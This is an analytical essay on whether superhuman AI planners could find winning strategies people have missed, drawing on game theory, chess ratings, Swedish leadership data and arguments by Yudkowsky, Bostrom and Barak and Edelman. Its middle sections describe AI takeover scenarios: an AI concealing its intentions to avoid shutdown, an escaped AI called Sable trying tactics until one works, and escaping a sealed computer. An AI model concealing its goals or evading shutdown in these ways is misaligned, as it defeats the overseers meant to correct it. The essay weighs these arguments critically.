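# Strategic slack: how far superhuman planners could find winning strategies that people have missed

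## What strategic slack is and how it can be measured

Strategic slack is the difference between the result a side now gets in a conflict and the best result it could get with the same resources and a better plan. A general has slack if he loses a battle that he could have won by placing the same troops differently. A political campaign has slack if it spends its money in the wrong districts. Better planning alone can change who wins when slack is large, but troops, money and luck mostly decide the outcome when it is small.

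The question of how much slack exists comes from board games. According to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the best chess programs have ratings above 3600. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882. Both sides start with the same sixteen pieces, so the programs' whole advantage comes from choosing better moves, which people had not found in centuries of serious play. There might be similar undiscovered ways to win in wars, elections, markets and the defence of computer systems. But physical limits, chance and adapting opponents might leave little to find there.

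If strategic slack is large and a machine that plans better than people can find it quickly, the machine's lead in intelligence could become power over everyone else without a matching lead in soldiers, factories or money. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point of this process a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for an agent to achieve complete world domination. The threshold depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, since a dominant actor may also have to be safe from later attacks.

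In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines that one country's military controls a vast number of AI systems more capable than the best human experts, and that no other country has the equivalent. He writes that the others would be "outsmarted at every turn" and compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. One use he lists for such systems is a "virtual Bismarck" that would advise a government on geopolitical strategy. The other uses he lists (autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda) are harder to classify, because a country with a million new drones has more resources as well as better plans.

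What counts as strategy rather than resources depends on the period in question. In a week-long battle, the weapons are fixed, so slack lies only in how commanders use them. Over ten years, choosing which weapons to develop is part of the strategy, so "the same resources" has to mean something like the same budget and population. A claim about slack over a week can therefore have little bearing on one about slack over a decade.

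### Perfect play and the opponent's mistakes

Slack has two sources. The first is the gap between how a side plays now and perfect play, which secures the best result that side can guarantee against any opponent. Game theorists call this equilibrium play in two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. The second source is the particular opponent's errors, because a plan made to exploit them can do better than perfect play.

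Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between perfect play and the best play against a particular opponent. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and suppose the opponent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. Always playing scissors wins a quarter and loses half, for an average of −0.25. Perfect play, which throws each shape at random a third of the time, averages exactly 0 against this opponent and every other, so no strategy gains anything against it on average.

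Now take a player who has been throwing scissors at this rock-lover. The player's slack is 0.5 a round, the distance from −0.25 to 0.25. Half of it comes from moving up to perfect play, and the other half from going past perfect play to paper. Writing u(x) for the average result of plan x against the opponent actually at the table:

slack = [u(perfect play) − u(current plan)] + [u(best plan against this opponent) − u(perfect play)]

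The second bracket is never negative, but the first can be if the current plan already exploits the opponent. In this example, a player who switched from paper to perfect play would score 0.25 less per round.

Exploiting errors also brings a risk that perfect play avoids. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents in games with hidden information, measures this risk as exploitability, the extra payoff an opponent can get, relative to equilibrium, with the best counter to a strategy. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero. Always throwing paper has an exploitability of one point a round, because an opponent who notices will throw scissors. One such round loses as much as four rounds of paper had earned.

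Tournament data show how much both sources matter in practice. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) studied 43 programs from competitions of the early 2000s, some deliberately weak, in matches of 1,000 rounds. The table gives the average result of five ways of playing against the field, and the most that any single program won against each.

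| Player | Average result per 1,000 rounds | Largest loss to any one program |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner of the second competition) | +288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder (winner of the first) | +255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | +232 | 112 |
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

The random player breaks even and loses nothing beyond noise (in theory its 9 should be 0). Since perfect play earns nothing in this game, all of Greenberg's 288 comes from other programs' mistakes. Phasenbott earns nearly as much, but a program that predicts it well can exploit it. Greenberg and Iocaine Powder are hardly exploitable, perhaps because of their design. Iocaine Powder keeps a set of strategies for predicting its opponent, along with random guessing, and plays whichever has done best so far. Greenberg extends the same scheme.

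Even Greenberg left some slack unexploited. Lanctot and colleagues also trained learning algorithms against each program separately, and the counter-strategies they found won an average of 420 points per 1,000 rounds. These scores show what errors are worth in a field where the organisers had deliberately included poor players, but they don't measure how many such errors competent generals or traders make.

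Poker is closer to real-life competition, because a player has to infer the opponent's habits from hands that are partly luck. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that learns from the history of many hands to profit from weak opponents while remaining competitive against equilibrium strategies. Its large gains came against opponents that the researchers had scripted, so it is still unclear how much a program could gain by exploiting a strong human player.

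Tic-tac-toe has no strategic slack. The game always ends in a draw when both players play perfectly, and most people learn to play perfectly in childhood. Against such a person, a superhuman planner cannot find a better strategy and will draw every game.

Chess lies between rock-paper-scissors and settings such as war. It has fixed rules and no chance or hidden information, so perfect play by both sides must lead to one definite result. Most experts believe that result is a draw, but nobody has computed it. A strong engine's advantage over people therefore gives a lower bound on the slack in human chess, while the upper bound remains unknown. Chess differs from rock-paper-scissors in that a perfect player benefits from most errors without knowing anything about the opponent, because a blunder leaves a lost position. War and politics have no agreed list of legal moves, which is part of what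 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, means when he calls such settings rich domains.

### Existence, search and response

People who argue about superhuman strategy often conflate three questions: whether better plans exist, how fast a planner can find them, and how long they work before opponents respond.

Playing paper every round is a better plan against the rock-lover, worth 0.25 a round. A player who does not know the opponent's habits needs about thirty rounds to find it, since an excess of rock that large takes that long to stand two standard errors clear of chance. The plan then works until the opponent notices the unbroken run of paper, which might take five rounds. The slack is real, but the plan is hardly worth having because it may take much longer to find than it lasts.

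The tournament programs also give some evidence about speed. Greenberg had to work out how each opponent played within a single match of 1,000 rounds. The learning algorithms practised against each program separately for millions of matches, and each resulting strategy had to face only that program. Some of the gap between 288 and 420 comes from Greenberg having to search during the game, though the comparison is rough because the methods also differed.

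The three questions are hard to tell apart in chess because its rules never change, practice games take almost no resources, and a strong move is still strong after the opponent has seen it. An engine can search in private and then use what it found for years. A planner in a real war gets few rehearsals, and the enemy watches each one. Superhuman chess is therefore good evidence on the first question (at least for chess) and much weaker evidence on the other two.

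Decisive power would need favourable answers to all three questions, although a plan that works only once can be enough if its gains are permanent. A surprise attack that destroys the enemy's air force does not have to work again, but a trading trick that rivals copy within a week earns only a week's profit.

### Ratings and odds

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The difference d between two ratings then gives the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win:

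expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of zero gives 0.5. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The 718-point gap between the best human rating and an engine rated 3600 gives the engine an expected score of about 0.98, but engines and humans are mostly rated in separate pools, and only ratings from the same pool are strictly comparable.

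A rating of this kind assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors would all receive the same rating, so the formula would predict even odds for every match, although paper always beats rock. They found a similar cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

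*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when skill can't be ranked on a single scale, the ratings players settle at depend on how often each pair meets. A commander or hedge fund with an excellent record may likewise owe part of it to which opponents they faced and how often.

How much this weakens the measure probably depends on the level of play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, examined nine games and argued that their strategies form the shape of a spinning top. The top's height represents general strength, and its width represents the number of styles of equal strength that beat one another in a cycle. It is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play, where style matters little. If real conflicts have this shape, and if people are still in the wide part, then much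 of the available slack lies in finding the counter to a particular rival's style. Both conditions are guesses, since the evidence comes from games that people designed for competition.

Elo ratings also express skill in expected results, with no unit for resources. Chess odds, in which the stronger player starts with less material, provide one. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when people often played chess for money, a strong player would give up a pawn, a knight or even the queen at the start to tempt a weaker one into a wager. If the handicap is raised until the two players score equally, the missing material measures the difference in skill. For example, if a master needs an extra knight to hold an engine to an even score, the engine's better choice of moves is worth a knight at that level of play.

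The exchange rate between planning skill and material depends on the game as well as the players. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, captured pieces change sides and return to the board, so an initial lead in material counts for less than it does in chess. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, no amount of planning skill makes up for some small handicaps. An ordinary adult who gets a free mark in the centre and the first move can force a win against any opponent. In war, the corresponding quantity would be the numerical superiority at which a worse plan breaks even with a better one, and in business, the extra capital that makes up for worse decisions. Researchers cannot replay a real conflict with one side slightly weaker, so they have to estimate these rates from battles and markets that differ in many other ways.

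Most of the debate about how much strategic slack exists outside games is between three views. Yudkowsky holds that nearly every real setting is too rich for people to have found its best strategies, so a much more intelligent planner would find ways to win that nobody had thought to guard against. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that extra intelligence soon stops helping with long-range strategy, because the world is too chaotic for elaborate plans and the planner's opponents would be people with powerful AI tools of their own. Amodei fears an AI with Bismarck's skill at strategy, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* he argues that intelligence can bring large gains only as fast as experiments, data, human institutions and physical law allow.

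## The view that the real world is full of undiscovered winning strategies

Yudkowsky's argument that real conflicts contain undiscovered winning strategies starts from his idea of a rich domain. He calls a setting rich, relative to human intelligence, if its space of possible plans is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and if people don't know enough about the setting to easily prove that a given goal is out of reach. He wrote this definition for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where he set out much of his thinking about advanced AI in the mid-2010s.

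Chess as a set of rules meets the condition on size, since nobody can search all its lines of play. But the rules still allow some firm proofs, such as that a player with a bare king cannot checkmate anyone, however clever he is. That proof doesn't settle who wins the prize in a real match, because a player can do things the rules don't mention. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of them: annoying the opponent, bribing him with candy, drugging him, shooting him, switching pieces while he looks away, paying the referees, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In the most elaborate example, the player makes badly designed circuits work as a radio, reaches a wireless network and builds a smarter machine on the Internet, which then remakes the world so that it looks as if the player had won.

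Yudkowsky's spectrum from narrow to rich settings starts with abstract tic-tac-toe, followed by abstract chess, abstract Go, tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the Internet, and the real world as a whole. Tic-tac-toe against a live person ranks as richer than abstract Go because a player can distract or pay the person.

The radio has a precedent from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to wire transistors into a circuit that produced a steady oscillation. Such an algorithm improves designs through random changes and selection. Some of the resulting circuits produced the oscillation by acting as radio receivers and picking up a signal from nearby computers, which nobody had intended. The case supports Yudkowsky's point that designers overlook options in physical settings. But the algorithm found this option by testing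 one real circuit after another, without any foresight.

Yudkowsky also puts a number on the claim that almost all real settings are rich. He writes that people should assign at least a one-in-three probability that they cannot foresee what a superintelligence might do if it has more options than a machine that only reports whether statements in set theory have proofs. He was writing for engineers who have to contain such a system, and that probability is high enough to worry them. It is a weaker basis for a forecast, because people can miss some of the system's options without any of those options being good enough to win a war.

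### Options that the weaker side cannot list

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible plans in their own minds. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter, if it searches a part of the space that people handle badly, as the Sussex algorithm did.

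A weaker chess player can list every legal move in a position, even if he can't tell which is best. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong uncontainability" for cases where the weaker side can't even list the options, because the stronger side's plans depend on facts that the weaker side doesn't know. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the tenth century who has to cool a house. This person might suggest moving somewhere colder, or diverting a stream through the living room. Even with an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, he would not expect it to work until someone explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity drives a compressor.

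The argument from later knowledge is that if people of an earlier century could not have recognised a modern solution even with the drawing in front of them, our own failure to think of a winning strategy is weak evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky notes that people had the same brains in the tenth and twentieth centuries, and asks why ours should be the first generation with "the real true laws of the universe". The blogger Scott Alexander applies the argument to the larger gap in intelligence between chimps and humans. In Astral Codex Ten (2025), he writes that a chimp might feel safe from people once it has climbed a tree, because it could not predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. He attributes the argument to "speculators" and contrasts them with more sober thinkers, who point out that some of the imagined feats may be physically impossible.

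### Bostrom's strategist and the 2025 book

Bostrom presents a similar idea in chapter 6 of his 2014 book, where he describes several "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the chapter, describes the strategizing superpower as the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Other superpowers include intelligence amplification and social manipulation. An AI that starts with one narrow skill could use it to build others. For example, an AI that is good at AI research could give itself better social skills.

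Strategizing matters most in the middle of Bostrom's takeover scenario. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of the chapter, the AI first improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent. It then uses the strategizing superpower to develop a robust plan for its long-term goals, and may hide its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down. Once it is strong enough, it drops the secrecy. Bostrom holds that we can foresee the general outcome "without knowing anything about the detailed means", at least if the AI has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states the premise more strongly. It gives the system both the cognitive and the physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control,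 though planning alone supplies only the cognitive means.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, the questions taken up in the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", include whether the AI would need impossible technology and whether it would take a long time to gain a decisive technological lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the book apart from wanting a "probably" before "dies", compares the main point to chess in his *Book Review*. A person can know that he will lose to a far better player without knowing which moves will beat him. Mowshowitz adds that in the real world the loser probably won't know why he lost even afterwards.

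MIRI's Malo Bourgon restated the view on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He imagined a system as far above people as people are above ants. He thought whoever had it could develop technologies we would struggle to imagine now, and would probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor.

### The argument as premises

Put together, these writings give an argument with five premises:

1. Real conflicts contain winning plans that nobody has thought of.
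2. The fact that people cannot think of such a plan is only weak evidence that none exists.
3. The planner needs one plan that works, while its opponents have to stop all of them.
4. A much more intelligent planner can find a working plan in time to use it.
5. The plan is worth enough to make up for the planner's shortage of resources.

If all five hold, greater intelligence can beat much greater resources.

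### Whether the unfound plans exist

Calling a domain "rich" adds no evidence for the first premise. In *Advanced agent properties* on Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a rich domain as one where more computing power keeps yielding improvements, large or small, over the best current solution. He excludes hard problems that have one good answer and no gradually better answers leading up to it, and grants that an advanced agent might do no better on them than a human. Calling war rich in this sense means claiming that more thinking would improve on current plans, which is what someone who doubts that war has much strategic slack would deny.

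The 2025 book's definition of superintelligence, which Mowshowitz quotes, has a similar gap. It describes a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction and steering, "at least, those problems where there is room to substantially improve over human performance". If good generals already command armies almost perfectly, a machine could meet this definition without commanding them any better.

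Yudkowsky's other reason for the premise is that most things in the real world affect most other things. In his draft notes on Arbital, he gives the exception of a pebble thrown on Earth. It has some gravitational effect on the moon, but nobody could isolate and control that effect, so it gives a planner no usable option. The same may be true of much of what happens in an economy or a battle.

Better evidence comes from biology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why living things are so far from physical limits after billions of years of evolution. The nerve between a giraffe's brain and its throat runs down the whole neck, loops around the aorta and climbs back up, making it fifteen feet long. Rerouting it would take several genetic changes at once, each useless without the others. If a useful combination needs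 five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 will have all five. Even a single mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 percent takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. Human engineers can change many parts of a design at once, and in a few centuries they have built things that never evolved.

So a very long search can miss large improvements if its method is weak. Armies and political parties also tend to adjust whatever worked last time, so they may have missed plans that require many changes at once. But the comparison with evolution probably overstates the slack in human strategy because generals, unlike evolution, can look ahead and start again from nothing.

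### What later knowledge shows

Some arithmetic shows how far the argument from later knowledge goes. Suppose someone gives a probability p that a winning plan exists in some conflict, and thinks that people would have noticed it with probability s if it did. Since nobody has noticed one, the probability should become:

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 50 percent and s is 10 percent, the estimate falls only to 47 percent. If s is 90 percent, it falls to 9 percent. The air conditioner and chimp examples give good reasons to think that s is low, so the second premise is sound wherever important facts may still be missing. But a low s only keeps the estimate close to where it started, so someone who began at 5 percent is still at about 4.5 percent.

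A high p needs other support, and Yudkowsky draws it from history, in which cognitive advantages have repeatedly produced options that nobody foresaw. But the twentieth century's advantage over the tenth was mostly knowledge and industry, as his own remark about equal brains implies, and people acquired both through centuries of experiments. The blueprint would also have been useless to a tenth-century builder who understood it perfectly, because he had no electricity, motors or refrigerant. The air conditioner therefore adds no strategic slack relative to the tenth century's own resources. Yudkowsky could answer that a mind with better brains as well as better knowledge would gain more than we did. That seems likely, but the example doesn't show how quickly the gains would come.

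Unlike people in the tenth century, we know a good deal of physics and chemistry. Yudkowsky accepts this as an argument against the view that many winning strategies remain undiscovered. He writes that we know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to believe that no agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. He also cites the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations. Their absence would be even harder to explain if there were an undiscovered way to travel faster than light.

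People can also use known physics to work out what is possible before they know how to do it. The book's supplement grants that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess most inventions of the next hundred years but would not have been "totally helpless". In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. A two-terabyte memory card now holds about 1/57 of that amount, in a storage element a few times wider than his cube. Yudkowsky and Soares use such cases to defend their own forecasts. They write in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* that it is hard to predict which technology a superintelligence would build, but easier to predict that the technology would run close to physical limits.

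Physical law does not limit what a person can be talked into the way it limits chemistry. Yudkowsky singles out human psychology as a domain with many unknown pathways, where the exploits found so far have often seemed very surprising. His argument is therefore stronger for manipulation and deception than for chemistry.

### One plan is enough

The third premise is the argument's strongest part. If a planner has 50 independent plans and each has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. An opponent could correctly judge each plan unlikely to work and still lose. Mowshowitz reports that the book takes this lesson from computer security, where an attacker with enough time will find the one case in billions that breaks a system. Its story of an escaped AI called Sable follows the same pattern. Sable tries several tactics at each stage,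 some of them fail, and the plot requires only that one of them works.

This also explains why critics do little to weaken the argument by showing that one imagined attack wouldn't work. Yudkowsky wants designers to rule out whole classes of attack, and he is unsure how well they can. In *Strong uncontainability*, he considers an AI inside a sealed computer with no rich output channel, and leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence that it is contained is "more like 20% or 80%".

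The calculation assumes that the plans fail independently and that a failure has no consequences. If all 50 plans depend on the same condition, such as keeping control of certain computers, and that condition has a 30 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one plan succeeds can't exceed 30 percent. If a fifth of the failures expose the planner and prevent further tries, each try has a 5 percent chance of winning and a 19 percent chance of exposure, so the planner eventually wins only 5/(5 + 19), or about 21 percent, of the time. A defending army also doesn't have to foresee every attack, because it can often respond to one that has already begun.

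Defenders of the view reply that a superintelligence would choose tactics with this in mind, preferring plans whose failure looked like an accident and preparing in secret, as the one in Bostrom's scenario does. Mowshowitz thinks many people would suspect something in a case like Sable's, but that this would change little. He points to the book's example of leaded gasoline, which people kept using for a long time despite clear warning signs. But lead did its damage slowly, so the example is weaker evidence of how governments would react to an open attack.

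### Finding the plan in time

The chess comparison gives the fourth premise the least support, because a planner in a war has a deadline. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a machine superintelligence running on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that rate, the 72-hour head start that Yudkowsky imagines on Arbital would give it the equivalent of about 82 years of human thought. His short story *That Alien Message*, which he names as the paradigm example of a rich domain, also depends on a speed advantage. In the story, humanity thinks much faster than the inhabitants of a universe outside its own. It has years to study each of their brief messages, works out their universe's physics, and eventually tricks them into mixing proteins that build machines for it.

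Thinking faster doesn't speed up the physical processes a plan depends on. The supplement cites algae as proof that tiny solar-powered factories can copy themselves, some in less than a day. But a culture that doubles every twelve hours would grow only 64-fold in 72 hours. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that biology sets only a lower bound on what is possible, since smaller machines can generally run faster and evolution built its own from proteins, which are held together by weak forces. They accept that an AI would have to spend time on physical experiments but think that this "probably would not be much hindrance". The three views differ sharply on how far a planner can get without testing a plan, which doesn't depend on thinking speed alone.

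Some critics also object that finding the best solution to many problems takes more computation than any machine could perform. Others reply that a planner can win without the best solution. Yudkowsky once argued that a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Mowshowitz recalls that many people called this crazy. DeepMind's AI, which was not superintelligent, then solved much more than special cases. Its predictions are sometimes badly wrong, so biologists still run experiments. Useful answers can therefore take much less computation than perfect ones, though a planner may still have to check them.

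### Whether a plan can outweigh resources

The premise with the least argument behind it is that a superhuman planner's strategy would outweigh its opponents' resources. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues by analogy with Go, in which a superhuman player might beat the best human even after giving him a two-stone advantage. He writes that a sufficiently powerful AI might similarly "eat the stock market in a month starting from $1000" or, given a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start, defeat the world's combined military forces.

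The claims become much larger as they move from Go to markets and war. Two stones are a modest handicap on a board with 361 points. To turn $1,000 into even 1 percent of a stock market worth $100 trillion, a trader would have to double the money about 30 times, or more than once every trading day for a month. As the fortune grew, the trader's own orders would increasingly move prices against it. Yudkowsky says only that a sufficiently powerful AI might do these things. Chess games played at odds show how much material a given advantage in skill can make up for, but there is no comparable measure for markets or wars. The closest substitutes are historical cases such as Cortés and Pizarro, whose small forces helped bring down empires, but these are hard to interpret.

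One reply is that a clever planner with few resources could acquire more. An AI could pay people to act for it, and Mowshowitz cites Truth Terminal, an AI account with 250,000 followers and a crypto wallet nominally worth $51 million, as proof that AIs can get money. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even "merely human-level" AI could defeat us if it quickly came to rival human civilisation in total population and resources. He may be right, but then the AI would win through its numbers and resources, and the size of the strategic slack would hardly matter.

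All these replies work best when only one side has the superior planner. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if that planner has no intellectual peers. Mowshowitz counts Sable's lead over other AI systems among the hard steps in the book's story, and says the story would look different if similarly capable minds opposed Sable. An opponent with comparable planners could search for the same loopholes and close some of them first.

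## The view that intelligence soon stops paying in real conflicts

Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists, predict in their 2022 essay that AI will overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone could build a system that makes and carries out plans over years. But they doubt such a system would have much advantage over people who use AI for everything except long-range planning. They state their claims confidently but consider them only more likely true than false.

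They divide work by how soon anyone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before construction starts, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. Choosing stocks to earn the most by next week is a short-term goal in their sense, while taking over the world is a long-term one, since it might involve founding many companies, winning election campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

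### Why a longer horizon reduces the value of skill

Barak and Edelman's central claim is that skill at processing information brings smaller returns the further ahead one plans. Their main analogy is weather forecasting. Complex computer models predict the next few days far better than simple rules do, but this advantage shrinks for later dates until no model beats a simple baseline such as the seasonal average. Past that point, called the predictability horizon, a more intelligent forecaster does no better than one who knows the baseline. Barak and Edelman see the same pattern in economic forecasting. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to spend their effort on questions of medium difficulty, because rules of thumb are enough for the easiest questions and even elaborate statistics can't beat random guessing on the hardest.

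In a system where small errors grow exponentially, a huge gain in accuracy extends this horizon only a little. If errors double every T days, a forecaster who starts with an error e and can tolerate an error E can see ahead for

horizon = T × log₂(E/e)

A rival whose starting error is 1,000 times smaller can forecast about ten doubling times further ahead. If errors double every two days, that is twenty extra days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only twenty more. Barak and Edelman claim only that small differences at the start can change the outcome, not that economies or wars meet the mathematical definition of chaos. The formula therefore illustrates their argument but does not measure any real limit.

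Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could follow the reasoning and check the market share later. An AI chief executive might choose a plan with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because the player has an answer to every reply. The owners would have to follow such a plan blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such plans would help, and doubt that a sensible board would accept one.

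They also expect that long-range planning will be hard to teach by trial and error. If a system receives a reward only after H steps, and each step has a chance d of leading to a dead end, it reaches the reward with probability (1 − d)^H. With d at 5 percent, the probability is 36 percent for 20 steps and 0.6 percent for 100. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can do that in the real world.

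The argument about horizons depends on the assumption that a good long-range plan needs accurate long-range predictions. This is doubtful, because a planner can correct its course. A ship's captain can cross an ocean without knowing the weather on the day of arrival, because he gets a new forecast every morning. A government that judges each month slightly better than its rival may be far ahead after ten years, although neither could have predicted where it would end up. Barak and Edelman could answer that judging the next month is a short-term task, so a human leader with good AI advisers could do it too. Their case would then depend more on the quality of the advisers than on chaos.

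A reader commenting on the essay makes Yudkowsky's point that an AI needs only one strategy that works. Even if returns to intelligence generally diminish, there could be an exception, and Barak and Edelman don't claim to have ruled one out.

Another reader points out that scientists and engineers also work towards distant goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, before it was clear whether the outline would be useful. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Many chief executives, meanwhile, aim for a good next quarter. If this is right, comparing professions, as Barak and Edelman do with their main data, is a poor way to test how much intelligence matters at different time horizons.

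### The Swedish test scores

The data come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked the Swedish army's tests of conscripts to their later careers. The tests covered about 90 percent of men born between 1951 and 1980, mostly at age 18. A written test of reasoning gave each man a score from 1 to 9, with 5 for the middle 20 percent and 9 for the top 4 percent. The table gives the averages that Barak and Edelman report, with their approximate conversion into standard deviations above the mean.

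| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
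| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. The average head of a large firm is far below that level, and scores lower than the average doctor while earning three times as much. Dal Bó and colleagues put mayors and members of parliament slightly higher than the table does, at 0.68 and 0.84 standard deviations, which hardly affects the argument.

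The scores show that most Swedish leaders are not exceptional at reasoning tests. If most heads of large firms were in the top 0.1 percent, most would have scored 9. But everyone in the top 4 percent gets a 9, so the data can't show whether the few best leaders come from the very top.

These averages don't show that more intelligence would add little to leadership, because they describe who gets the job, which depends on other traits as well. Army psychologists also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated their potential as leaders, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Mayors scored more than a full point above the average man on this leadership rating. Academic economists and political scientists, who outscored the mayors on the reasoning test, had some of the lowest leadership scores in the comparison. The two scores correlate at only 0.34, so few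 people are near the top on both. A firm that needs both traits will usually hire someone below the top on each, even if more of either would raise its profits. To find out what intelligence is worth in a leader, researchers would have to compare how firms or towns fared under higher-scoring and lower-scoring leaders.

One pattern in the table even suggests the opposite. Barak and Edelman count dealing with more people as part of a longer horizon, but the average score of chief executives rises with the size of the firm. Among politicians, it rises from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Large firms may be able to hire whichever candidates they want, but if intelligence mattered less in larger organisations, they would have less reason to choose the cleverer ones.

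Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection in a footnote. They accept that companies might all do better with smarter chief executives, but don't find this "a particularly plausible equilibrium", given how much chief executives earn. Firms that pay so much would presumably already have hired smarter people if that brought in more profit. This reasoning assumes that boards can recognise a good chief executive. In the same essay, they note that Steve Jobs did far better at Apple than at NeXT, his other computer company, and that people still dispute whether Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, was a success. If success is that hard to recognise even in hindsight, competition between firms may not lead them to the best leaders.

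The data in the table also cover only humans, and the gap between mayors and doctors is about 0.6 standard deviations. A weak relation between intelligence and leadership among people would be some evidence about a far more intelligent machine, but the relation could change outside the measured range.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a similar observation, that the most powerful people are not the smartest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, replies that powerful people hire intelligence, for example by employing physicists. This explains why leaders don't need top scores themselves, but it also fits Barak and Edelman's picture, in which a human leader hires AI engineers.

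### People with tools of their own

Barak and Edelman think an AI could take control only if every powerful AI in several key fields had long-term goals. Otherwise people could use AI with short-term goals to defend themselves. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The second firm would need a much better chief executive to win, since both firms have the same AI help below that level.

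They give two reasons to expect that short-term tools will keep up. First, developers may be able to extract useful parts from a system with long-term goals. For example, ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, improved the chess engine Stockfish, which later beat programs of AlphaZero's type. Second, checking an idea is usually easier than discovering it. Undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years of science to discover. An AI adviser could therefore explain a plan to a leader who would never have thought of it.

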